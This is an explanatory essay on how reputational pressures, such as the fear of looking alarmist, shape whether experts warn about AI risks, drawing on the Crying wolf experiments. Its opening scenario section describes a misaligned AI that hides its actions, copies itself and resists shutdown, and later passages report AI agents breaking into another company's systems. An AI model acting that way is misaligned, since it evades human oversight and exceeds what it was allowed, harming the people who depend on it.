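# How social and reputational pressures shape public and expert engagement with AI risk scenarios

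## AI risk scenarios and the people who argue about them

An AI risk scenario describes how artificial intelligence could do harm, including what the systems would be able to do, who or what would direct them, and how bad the result would be. Computer scientists, philosophers, companies and governments have argued about such scenarios for well over a decade. Much of the argument is about evidence, but some of it is about reputation, because a scientist who says that AI might kill everyone, or that this fear is silly, does so in front of colleagues, employers, funders and reporters. The reactions she expects from them affect whether she speaks and how she words her view. As a result, people can take a scenario more or less seriously than its evidence warrants.

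### The scenarios

Loss of control is the scenario behind most talk of extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, uses the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In the usual version, a company builds a system that can plan over long periods and act through computers without supervision. The system's goals differ from what its makers intended, a fault that researchers call misalignment. People are an obstacle to those goals, so the system hides what it is doing, copies itself to other machines and resists attempts to switch it off. It does all this without malice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the point in 2003 with a thought experiment, retold in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, about a machine that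 is instructed to make as many paper clips as possible and ends up turning the whole Earth into paper clip factories. Some versions add a stage in which AI systems improve AI faster than humans can follow. Using evidence from before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for any of this, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

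Deliberate misuse needs only a person with bad intentions and a capable tool. In the biological version, someone uses AI to design a new pathogen, makes it in a laboratory and releases it in several places at once. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds novices back. The evidence for the cyber version is stronger. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations, although it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might within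 months be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing billions of dollars in damage.

An attack like that could kill people without ending humanity, and the usual terms reflect the difference. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, whether or not it causes extinction. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People frequently switch between the two terms, often within a single interview.

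Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or is about to cause, such as bias, fraud, misinformation and job loss. Nobody seriously disputes that they happen, but how often is less clear. There is good evidence that criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate imagery, though systematic figures on prevalence are scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

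The optimistic scenarios differ just as much. In the boldest, abundance, machines do the work and nobody needs a job. A more modest hope is for faster science and better medicine. A third view is that AI will be an ordinary, manageable change. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* presents this view as a move from apocalyptic forecasts to the everyday struggles of businesses trying to use the technology. None of these scenarios is easy to rule out, since AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically.

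Participants often reduce these scenarios to one number, "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that advanced AI ends in extinction or a comparable disaster. The estimates in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cover nearly the whole scale. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who founded the company AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates differ partly because some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two people who both say 10% may therefore be forecasting different events. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose figure is 10% to 20%, calls such estimates a wild guess.

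### Who stresses what

A warner publicly says that a risk deserves costly precautions, and a reassurer publicly says that a feared risk is small or remote. People from different professions take on each role, though some professions tend toward one.

Leaders of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, tend to warn of AI's dangers while promising benefits. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25% while his company builds the technology. New Humanist observes that these leaders also tend to trust their own future superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while fearing everyone else's. In 2016, Elon Musk accused Google DeepMind of wanting one mind to rule the world, and he now presents his own company, xAI, as a trustworthy developer.

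The most visible warnings from researchers at these companies are about loss of control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and says the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Others close to the industry dismiss such warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, told Gulf News that the extinction arguments are science fiction and help the companies recruit.

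Academics disagree about AI risk. Hinton and Yampolskiy warn of the dangers, while the psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), is among those who want to separate AI safety from AI doom. Researchers on the ethics and social effects of AI mostly stress immediate harms, and some of them regard the extinction debate as an obstacle. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* gives two reasons for this. The first is that the idea of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete to build one, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Linnea Laestadius, who studies AI and public health, told Kokal in *'AI doomers' and which risks they choose to highlight* that the companies may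 prefer discussing catastrophe to discussing surveillance, environmental damage or the exploitation of workers who help to train the models. The journalist Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds data centres and AI weapons to the list. All three arguments assume that attention to one kind of risk takes attention away from another, which is an empirical claim that could be false.

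Safety campaigners want development to slow or stop. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Investors are harder to characterise, because they talk more about returns than about scenarios. Prakash Narayanan spent almost 20 years in investment banking and private equity before he became a commentator on AI. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate Shapira published, he argued that somebody has to pay for every data centre, so a competitive market will keep any single AI from dominating the future. One commentator is poor evidence about investors in general. Politicians answer to voters whose complaints about AI began with jobs, power bills and data centres. A few politicians have also taken up extinction, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

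Sorting people into camps this way hides how many of them belong to several. Kaste, in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, interviewed Jonathan Liu, the founder of a start-up whose AI agent picked matches for users of a dating app. Liu hopes that superintelligence will bring a utopia in which nobody has to work again, but he also acknowledges that it could kill everyone. Narayanan expects AI to begin improving itself within a year and gives a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have discarded every human body for a silicon one, yet his p(doom) for that date is "literally zero". Both men's views are consistent, because what could happen, how likely it is, whether it would be bad and what deserves work today are separate questions. The labels "doomer" (a half-mocking word for someone who expects catastrophe) and "optimist" merge them.

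### Some concepts from social science

Reputational pressure arises when a person expects to lose standing, trust or career prospects by saying something. A dinner guest who thinks the fish smells off, for example, risks insulting the cook for nothing if she speaks up and the fish is fine. According to a New York Times essay, which Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* carried in Romanian, people who predict AI disaster face a similar problem, because a person who runs ahead of everybody else shouting about what is coming looks mad.

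Outcome bias can further damage a person's reputation. It means judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what people knew when they made it. Suppose a family drives inland before a hurricane and the storm veers out to sea. Their neighbours laugh at them, although the forecast gave the family good reason to leave.

Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which many people privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks that few others do. It can arise from silence alone. When a lecturer asks for questions after a difficult lecture and no hand goes up, each baffled student concludes that the others understood. Preference falsification, its active counterpart, is publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. For example, an employee might praise the boss's reorganisation in a meeting and curse it on the train home. If everyone in the meeting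 does the same, they will be as mistaken about one another's views as the students were, because they hear only praise.

The remaining two concepts, framing and salience, concern audiences. Framing means presenting the same matter in a way that makes some aspects stand out more than others. For example, a butcher can label the same mince "80% lean" or "20% fat". Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Someone may sincerely tell a pollster that they worry about the state of the oceans, then vote based on housing prices. Worry about AI is easy to confuse with salience, because someone who hasn't thought about extinction all year may still give a frightened answer when asked about it.

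### From the margins to the front page

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine much more intelligent than people would be hard to control and might take over the world to reach its goals. The subject was then marginal in computer science, though it had some famous supporters. In 2015 Sam Altman, the future head of OpenAI, called superintelligence "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to New Humanist. But the best-known people who warned about it at the time, Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, were not AI researchers, and people in the field could discount their views for that reason.

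Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and he was working for the Chinese search company Baidu when he gave an interview that Robohub (2015) listed on 27 February 2015. In the text, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he opens with "those of us shipping AI technology" and says that he does not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he does not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years and that he did not know how to work on it productively so far in advance, though people often remember the line as a claim that the danger is imaginary. He was more concerned about job loss. By 2017, in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), his comparison was a little harsher and was aimed at anyone "worrying about evil AI killer robots today". It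 would be outcome bias to fault Ng merely because AI has since advanced quickly. His argument should be judged by what researchers knew in 2015, when, as he pointed out, translation programs had processed far more text than any human could read and still translated worse.

Concern about extinction from AI gained respectability in 2023, when leading researchers and executives, including Amodei, signed a public statement acknowledging the risk (Michigan Public, 2025) and governments met at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety. But at the 2025 Paris summit, policymakers moved away from existential risk. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* welcomed this shift for the time being because resources were short and other risks more urgent, though it still asked policymakers to understand the long-term threat. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces a feature that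 MIT Technology Review ran in a package of stories about correcting hype. The feature begins, "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer." A Bloomberg analysis, which Insider.gr carried in Greek, said that for most of two years the doomers had seemed to be losing the argument and attention had gone to the economics of AI.

AI risk reached the front pages in September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning and weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into another company's systems. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*, points out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and that this warning differed in its reach and political context. That is a good reason to study how risks get attention, but new evidence may also have mattered, because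 AI systems had become far more autonomous in the preceding year and the break-in was new. A single episode cannot separate the two influences. Skeptics now faced social pressure too. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* appeared that autumn, and a scientist who doubts that AI will cause extinction would not want to be called a "denier".

### The path from belief to public opinion

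Suppose a researcher privately puts the chance of disaster from AI at one in ten. She may keep the number to herself, for fear of her colleagues or her employer. If she speaks, her choice of words matters, because "a serious tail risk" will spread differently from "this could kill us all". Her peers then treat her as brave, confused or self-interested, and reporters consider their reactions when deciding whether to quote her. Editors pick a few such statements out of many and give them headlines. Readers become alarmed, bored or suspicious of her motives, and pollsters measure some of these reactions. The next researcher with the same private estimate sees the headlines, the polls and what happened to the first researcher before deciding whether to say anything.

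## Why warning about an unlikely disaster is costly to the person who warns

A researcher who puts the chance of an AI disaster at one in ten thinks it will probably not happen. If she warns about it anyway, she will most likely have asked for expensive precautions against something that never came. She may still have been right to warn. People insure their houses for the same reason, and nobody calls them alarmists if there is no fire. But homeowners pay for their own insurance, whereas the researcher is asking other people to pay for the precautions, and they may later ask her what the money achieved.

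### A model of the decision to warn

The simple arithmetic model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much a warner's interests may differ from everyone else's.

Suppose that a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L, and that a precaution costing C would prevent the whole loss. Without the precaution, society loses pL on average. With it, society loses C for certain. The precaution is worth buying when pL is greater than C, or in other words when

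p > C/L.

If a precaution costs $10 billion and the disaster it prevents would cost $1 trillion, the precaution is worth taking when the chance of disaster is above 1%, and society should want to hear about any risk above that level. Most of these warnings will be about disasters that would not have happened anyway. If society faced a hundred separate risks of 2% each, it would spend $1 trillion on precautions. About 98 of them would turn out to have been unnecessary, but the other two would save $2 trillion.

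Now take the warner, and suppose for the moment that she cares only about her reputation. She gains G if she warns and the disaster strikes, and she loses B if she warns and it doesn't. If she says nothing, her reputation stays where it was. Warning is therefore worth pG − (1 − p)B to her on average, which is positive when

p > B/(B + G).

If being proved wrong would hurt her as much as being proved right would help her, this threshold is 50%. She will keep quiet about risks of 2%, 10% and 40%, although society ought to prepare for all of them. Her formula doesn't include C or L, so a bigger disaster or a cheaper precaution doesn't lower her threshold. It would fall to 1% only if being proved right helped her 99 times as much as being proved wrong hurt her.

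Some warners also get something whatever happens, such as interviews, book sales, donations or a following. Call this attention reward A. It adds the same amount to the value of speaking in both cases, so the threshold becomes

p > (B − A)/(B + G).

The table works this out for a few cases, in arbitrary units of reputation.

| Loss if wrong (B) | Gain if right (G) | Attention reward (A) | She warns about risks above |
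|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 25% |
| 100 | 100 | 98 | 1% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With an attention reward of 98, the warner wants exactly what society wants. Above 98, she starts to warn about risks too small to justify the precaution, and from 100 upwards she benefits from warning about anything, including things she does not believe. The model can therefore produce too few warnings or too many, depending on A. Both could easily occur in one society at the same time, since a junior scientist with no following has almost no A, while a full-time commentator may have a large A, and perhaps a small B as well if his audience enjoys being alarmed.

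A person who warns of human extinction can never receive the G in the last row of the table, because if she is right, nobody will be left to say so. If she cared only about her reputation, and warning brought her no attention, she would never speak, however likely she thought extinction was. In practice, she can hope for partial vindication, for example if smaller accidents of the kind she described start to happen.

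Reassurers face the opposite incentives. Suppose a reassurer's reputation gains g if no disaster comes and loses b if one does. Reassuring people then helps his reputation on average when p is below g/(g + b), which is again 50% if g and b are equal. In that case, for any risk between 1% and 50%, telling people not to worry is better for one's reputation than telling them to prepare, even though preparing is the better policy. The reassurer can do this without saying anything false, since a 10% risk is unlikely, but he is mistaken if he concludes that nobody should spend money on it.

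The model leaves out conscience, which is presumably why many people warn at all. It also assigns no penalty to silence. If an expert who kept quiet would lose S after a disaster, her threshold drops to B/(B + G + S), or one third when all three are equal. *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* similarly argues that environmental scientists endanger their credibility by exaggerating, but might endanger it just as much by staying out of the argument over threats they judge to be extreme. The penalty for silence probably applies most to official advisers, whose job is to speak up, since it is hard to blame a university researcher for hiding a worry nobody knew she had.

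### Seniority, repetition and false alarms

The economics paper *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) derives a threshold of the same form for a related problem. In its model, an expert recommends either a safe option or a risky one, for example a standard treatment or an innovative one. Safe advice reveals nothing about her ability. If her employer carries out the risky advice, everyone sees whether it worked and revises their opinion of her. She recommends the risky option only when its chance of success exceeds B/(B + G), where B is here the standing she would lose from a failure and G is her total gain from a success.

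Lukyanov and Vlasova's model does not fit warnings perfectly. In the model, "success" means that a treatment or product worked, and the outcome stays hidden if nobody takes the advice, whereas a storm arrives or doesn't regardless of whether anyone listened to the forecast. The model includes a bonus, but the expert receives it only after a success, so it lowers her threshold, though never to zero. A reward of attention could lower it to zero. Still, for the speaker, calling for a $10 billion precaution is much like recommending an unproven treatment, because she is putting her name to something expensive that may look foolish later.

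Lukyanov and Vlasova's main result is that senior experts can have a higher threshold for speaking. This happens if a visible failure damages a respected expert more than a novice, while a success adds little to an already high reputation. A novice who stands to lose 100 and gain 100 speaks when her chance of success is above 50%, but a professor who stands to lose 300 and gain 100 waits until it is above 75%. (Senior experts' advice is also more likely to be followed, but in the model this doesn't change the threshold, because it scales gains and losses equally.) Applied to warnings, this would mean that the experts with the most influence are the most reluctant to warn. The result depends on the assumption about failures, however, and Lukyanov and Vlasova give counterexamples in which the threshold falls as reputation rises. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, gives his estimate publicly. Perhaps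 he is an exception, or perhaps such a prize makes a person so secure that the damage from a failure hardly matters.

An expert who expects to warn again has another reason to be careful, because she needs people to believe her next time. *Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) studies this problem in settings such as cybersecurity, where an adversary can choose when to attack. By waiting, the adversary makes the expert's warnings look false and tires out the people who hear them. But the delays also make the expert less tempted to exaggerate, since a few more false alarms could ruin her credibility. Someone who plans to misuse an AI system could also delay an attack to discredit warnings, which cannot happen with a natural hazard such as a hurricane.

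Officials responsible for other people's safety may instead warn too readily. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) models an authority that can have an incentive to order people out of a building on a weak sign of danger, and the people learn not to obey. In the model, better detection solves this problem if people know about the improvement. Making the order more burdensome for the authority to give can also solve it, which suggests that some burden on the person who warns helps by discouraging careless alarms.

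The audience can add to the excess. According to *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, people who feel strong emotion about a danger often fail to distinguish a high probability from a low one, and then exaggerate the benefits of prevention. A frightening enough warning might therefore lead society to buy precautions against risks whose probability is well below C/L. If frightening warnings also earn the most attention, A will be largest for the warnings that need the most checking. Which error is more common with AI still depends on the sizes of B, G and A for real people, which can't be derived from a formula.

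### Experiments on the fear of looking alarmist

The main experimental evidence on B comes from Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), who ran ten studies with 5,342 participants for *Crying wolf*. It appeared as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford institute that studied questions such as existential risk. The institute's final publication list, from when it closed in July 2025, dates the paper 2025 and names no journal for it, though it does for many others, so the paper had apparently not passed journal review by then. The researchers published their data and materials along with their preregistrations, which are plans fixed in advance that make it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

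In Study 1, 397 Americans recruited online imagined that they were experts on biological risks who believed there was a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus emerging within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions of people. If the virus never emerged, the money would have been wasted. On these terms, the vaccine is clearly worth its cost. Even if the virus killed only one million people, a 5% chance of it would mean 50,000 expected deaths, so the vaccine would cost $200,000 per expected life saved.

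The researchers randomly assigned participants to two equal groups, telling one that a warning would carry their name and the other that they would remain anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 with a name and 5.25 without one. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 with a name and 2.90 without one. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance, and because the assignment was random, anonymity must have caused them.

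The effect is modest, though. People who would have to sign their warning still scored above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant leaned towards warning in either case. The gap in willingness covers about a ninth of the scale and is smaller than the gap in worry, which suggests that a fair number of people expected blame and were prepared to accept it. The scenario also stated that the money would be wasted if no virus came. Real precautions, such as better laboratories or faster vaccine production, often have other uses, which a warner could cite in her defence.

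Anonymity removes B, G and A from the model, since nobody can blame, praise or follow a person they can't identify. Participants were more willing to warn when anonymous, which implies that the blame they imagined outweighed any imagined glory. But a person filling in an online questionnaire has no audience, book or donors to think about. The studies show that fear of blame makes people less willing to warn, but they didn't measure the appeal of a reward for warning, so they cannot show that warnings in general are too rare.

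In Study 2a, 539 American participants imagined that they were about to warn society, under their own names, about a storm that might form within three months. For some, the storm had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and for others a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected number of deaths was about a million either way. Participants then rated how willing they would be to pay a quarter of a month's income to give the warning anonymously instead. Willingness averaged 3.67 for the unlikely storm and 3.24 for the likely one, and fear of blame averaged 4.39 and 3.65, respectively. The model predicts this difference, because someone who warns of a 1% risk will look wrong 99 times in 100.

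The comparison cannot isolate the effect of low probability, because the researchers had to make the unlikely storm a hundred times deadlier to keep the expected deaths equal. Some participants may have wanted to hide because they would be predicting 100 million deaths, which sounds wild at any probability, or because they feared causing a panic. The studies of policymakers and AI researchers have the same problem. It may not matter much for AI risk, where the scenarios that people consider least likely are usually also the worst.

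Study 2b repeated the storm scenario in Mandarin with 381 Chinese participants. They were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whether the storm was likely or unlikely, and they were particularly concerned about blame. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people in a more collectivist culture care more about what others think of them, though they call for further research. The Chinese participants might instead have been thinking of the authorities rather than their neighbours, or the difference might reflect how people in different countries use rating scales. Because participants were not randomly assigned to countries, these explanations are hard to separate.

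Policymakers might cope with blame better than most people because they get so much of it. Study 3 asked 498 elected members of American local governments to imagine that they alone knew about a threat to their municipality's revenue, either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. They would warn the public in an opinion article in the local newspaper, which they could sign or publish anonymously. Caviola and colleagues report that the policymakers favoured anonymity more for the unlikely loss. The averages on the five-point scale were 3.87 for the unlikely loss and 4.14 for the likely one, which supports that conclusion only if higher numbers mean a stronger wish to sign. If they do, the difference is reliable but small, about a quarter of a point, and policymakers in both groups leaned towards signing. That isn't very surprising, since elected politicians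 benefit from having their names in the newspaper.

Study 4 is the one directly about AI, and its participants were 500 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They imagined warning society and the government over the next five years about risks from advanced AI, such as job losses, suffering in AI systems and catastrophic events. One risk was unlikely but severe and the other was likely but moderate, and the researchers were to treat both as equally important to prepare for. Fear of criticism averaged 3.56 for the unlikely, severe risk and 2.96 for the likely, moderate one.

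The participants were the people whose warnings matter, and they answered about their own subject, so this is better evidence than asking members of the public to imagine themselves as virologists. However, the study measured fear of criticism, not whether that fear keeps researchers silent. The Study 1 participants suggest that many would speak anyway. The result also does not show whether the fear comes from the low probability of the disaster or from the reputation of extinction talk in computer science. The study dates from 2024 at the latest. After the events of September 2026, a machine-learning researcher might expect less criticism for raising the subject, and possibly some for dismissing it.

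### How people judge a warner when nothing happens

The fear of being blamed for a warning has some basis. In Study 8, judges and lawyers considered a decision to warn less justifiable when the risk had not materialised than when it had. They showed this outcome bias even though their profession requires them to assess a person's actions by what she could have known at the time. Newspaper columnists, who lack that training, are unlikely to judge a warner more fairly.

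Professional forecasters describe the same treatment. In the interviews reported in *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), one forecaster of product demand said that customers blame the forecast for lost sales while "ignoring the fact that this is supposed to be a stochastic type of signal", meaning one that will sometimes miss by chance. Another called forecasting "the most thankless job around". A third described manufacturers who felt betrayed when they set up production to match a forecast and the orders never came. These are anecdotes from people who benefit if their errors are excused, and most of the forecasts concerned ordinary business, but unlike the experiments, they come from real jobs.

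Some loss of trust after a false alarm can be reasonable. An audience usually cannot see the warner's evidence, so it has to judge her partly by what happens. One false alarm is very weak evidence against her judgement, but a long string of them is fairly good evidence. Suppose that a warner always speaks of "5% risks", and that people think she is equally likely to be careful, in which case 5% of the risks come true, or alarmist, in which case only one in a thousand does. After one warning passes without a disaster, the chance that she is careful should fall from 50% to about 49%. After twenty such warnings, it should fall to about 27%.

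That calculation gives some support to both sides of a debate among people concerned about AI. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* urges readers to ask what probability a warner gave and whether it was high enough to justify the precautions, rather than dismiss her when the catastrophe doesn't happen. *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* describes its author being asked whether AI safety people had raised false alarms about an earlier version of GPT, OpenAI's language model. It argues against the tempting reply that nobody had, because that reply concedes that a single mistaken warning would have been shameful, which makes people who see real risks afraid to mention them. The essay also acknowledges that a person could excuse any number of failed alarms by saying that each was only a small chance. To prevent this, it proposes keeping quantitative records of people's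 predictions and scoring them.

A warner can protect herself somewhat by stating the probability of the disaster at the start. In Study 9, participants judged someone who had warned of a risk that never materialised. They found her more trustworthy and less blameworthy if she had said how likely she thought it was. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn also found that the public is more likely to trust and follow warnings of snowstorms and icy roads when the authorities express them as probabilities.

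The probability that protects a warner's reputation may also make her warning easier to ignore. "There is a 5% chance that this will kill millions" gives a busy minister an excuse to turn to something else. A reporter may also leave out the percentage, and if the disaster does not come, readers will then remember a flat prediction that she never made. Study 9 measured how people judged her after the event, which is the right test of her reputation but does not show whether they would have bought the vaccine.

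In Study 7, participants were also more willing to warn when there was objective evidence of the risk. Caviola and colleagues give the example of an asteroid that anyone can see in the sky: if it misses the Earth, nobody will think the astronomer made it up. Arguments about loss of control have mostly lacked evidence that outsiders can check. They rest on expert judgement and long chains of reasoning about systems that do not exist yet, so the audience has to trust the person who warns, and that person takes the blame if the disaster doesn't happen. Outsiders could investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. By this reasoning, it should have reduced the reputational risk of warning about autonomous AI agents, whether or not it made extinction much more likely.

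*Socio-meteorology* (2021), a study of flood warnings, describes the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings, as an open question. One questionnaire survey linked how accurate people thought a warning system was to their trust in the weather agency and to how they said they would respond, but many other studies treat the effect as a myth. People who could give a warning may therefore fear a worse reception than they would get, but the blame they expect is still what stops them from speaking.

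### Fear of blame outside the laboratory

All the main results in *Crying wolf* concern imagined warnings. Nobody in Study 2a actually gave up a quarter of a month's pay, and no policymaker faced public criticism afterwards. People often misjudge what they would do under pressure. Some who say they would give a warning might stay silent when they have to give it in public, while others who expect fear of blame to stop them might speak up in a real pandemic. Cases from outside the laboratory are harder to interpret, but they involve people whose careers were affected.

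Four OpenAI employees and two former ones anonymously signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies. These signers had something to lose, and they showed the same preference for anonymity that the experiments measured. They may have had reasons other than fear of being wrong, however, since an employee has reasons to hide her identity from her employer even if she is certain that she is right.

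Physics offers an older case. Before the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, began its experiments, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The physicists Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an analysis of the attempts to stop the collider in court, argues that particle physicists with doubts would very likely have feared serious damage to their careers if they spoke out. It also remarks that most people outside physics would not accept even a 1-in-5,000 risk to the planet for the sake of an experiment. The argument about careers is plausible, but it rests on incentives and cannot show that any physicist had doubts to hide. Experts may stay silent because they are afraid or because they have looked at the calculations and found them convincing, and outsiders cannot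 easily tell which. The collider has since run for years without harming anyone, as the physicists predicted, but a person who put the risk at 1 in 5,000 would also have expected that result.

The philosopher Huw Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, describes cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can occur near room temperature, as a topic caught in a reputational trap. He argues that critics paid too little attention to the harm of dismissing something that turns out to be real. A hospital emergency department accepts many false alarms to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack. Price thinks that wasting a little research on cold fusion would do far less harm than missing a source of energy. He has the same worry about scientists who warn of extreme risks and meet disapproval as doomsayers.

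Cold fusion is a risky example because many physicists would say that it earned its reputation by failing in the laboratory. They would take Price's own view, that the present signs are quite encouraging, as proof that the trap works as it should. The comparison between hospital and court holds even if they are right. How many false alarms a community ought to tolerate depends on how much harm a missed alarm would do. Scientists ordinarily wait until they are nearly sure before making a claim, a standard like the court's. That standard suits a claim about a new particle, but waiting that long to warn about a pandemic or an AI system out of control may mean warning too late.

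When a backlash comes, the individual seems to bear most of it. The interviewees in *Public backlash against science communicators*, who handle communication for universities and research institutions, widely reported that scientists withdrew from public life after criticism and harassment. Few thought that such attacks damaged the institution's prestige. Most of that hostility had nothing to do with failed predictions, so it is better evidence of the general risks of speaking in public than of the risks of raising a false alarm. But if a scientist loses a lot by looking alarmist and the university loses little, the university is better placed to take the risk.

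### Ways to lower the cost

Caviola and colleagues suggest that institutions should shift some of the risk away from experts by requiring them to list the dangers they see at regular intervals, including unlikely and speculative ones, with probabilities and recommendations. Experts would then be answering a routine question rather than raising an alarm unprompted. In the model, B falls because the institution has taken on part of the responsibility, and A falls because answering a routine question is unlikely to make anyone famous. This seems a good arrangement, but *Crying wolf* offers it as a proposal to try out, and the experiments did not test it.

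*Big bang, low bar* adds that the people who receive such answers need some restraint too. It gives the example of a hospital, where managers should not have the power to overrule consultants on critical care, however annoying they find them. A manager who begins to despise the messenger because he dislikes the message should treat this as a danger sign.

The other proposal is a formal channel for anonymous warnings, which the experimental result of Study 1 supports. The channel's operators would publish an expert's arguments, evidence and risk estimates, along with a description of her expertise and perhaps the kind of organisation she works for, but keep her name secret. Study 1 tested this idea under favourable conditions in one respect, because the researchers assured participants that decision-makers would take the warning seriously with or without a name. A real minister might not,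 since he would have only the operators' word that the anonymous biologist was a leading virologist and not a disgruntled student.

Anonymity also protects people who should not be warning. A careless expert who would have thought twice about signing her name can now send in every worry, and the model of evacuation orders suggests that this would lead to more false alarms. But an anonymous channel would also deter people who warn to gain interviews and followers. Somebody could find out which effect is larger by running such a channel for a few years and counting the false alarms. The signatories of the *Right to Warn* letter found a compromise that needed no institution. Some signed anonymously alongside colleagues who gave their names, and three well-known researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, put their own reputations behind the letter by endorsing it.

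## How experts' silence holds and how it breaks

A researcher considering warning about a 10% risk also watches her colleagues. If none of them has said anything, she expects to take the blame alone. She may also doubt her own estimate, because people who know as much as she does seem calm. Her colleagues watch her in turn and draw the same conclusions. A whole profession can therefore stay quiet about something many of its members worry about, and can suddenly start talking once a few of them do.

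### Softened warnings

Experts who hold back usually say something milder than what they believe, rather than nothing at all. Suppose twenty researchers each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, but each tells reporters that AI raises "some long-term questions worth studying" because that sounds sensible. Each knows that she has toned down her own statement but takes the other nineteen literally, so she concludes that she is the only one who is really worried. Next time, she chooses even milder words so as not to stand out, which gives the others more reason to think that they are alone. The result is pluralistic ignorance, even though nobody has told an outright lie.

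Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks that many people in AI policy soften their warnings. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official feared something much worse: that self-improving AI would wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

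If Soares tells the story accurately, the guests had softened their message for an official who didn't need it softened. But this is one anecdote from a campaigner who says he isn't free to share all the details of such dinners. He also says he sometimes hears the objection that elected officials are probably just saying what they know their supporters want to hear. If so, the official's alarm would be as weak a sign of private belief as the guests' caution was.

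Researchers have several possible motives for choosing milder words. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which collects arguments against worrying about AI, mentions fears that talk of danger will jeopardise funding, bring regulation or hurt the field's reputation. It adds that sensational news coverage has probably led many researchers to associate the subject with Hollywood films. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) argues that AI researchers who consider their work's effects on society usually choose near-term problems because colleagues accept those more readily. Neither work measures how many researchers act on these motives, and researchers may also choose near-term problems because they think those matter more.

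Climate scientists have had a similar argument. According to *Grand (meta) challenges in planetary health*, the climate scientist James Hansen has suggested that "scientific reticence" delayed public recognition of the danger, and only the most secure scientists have consistently been able to call for fundamental change. That is one writer's judgement, though Hinton's openness fits it.

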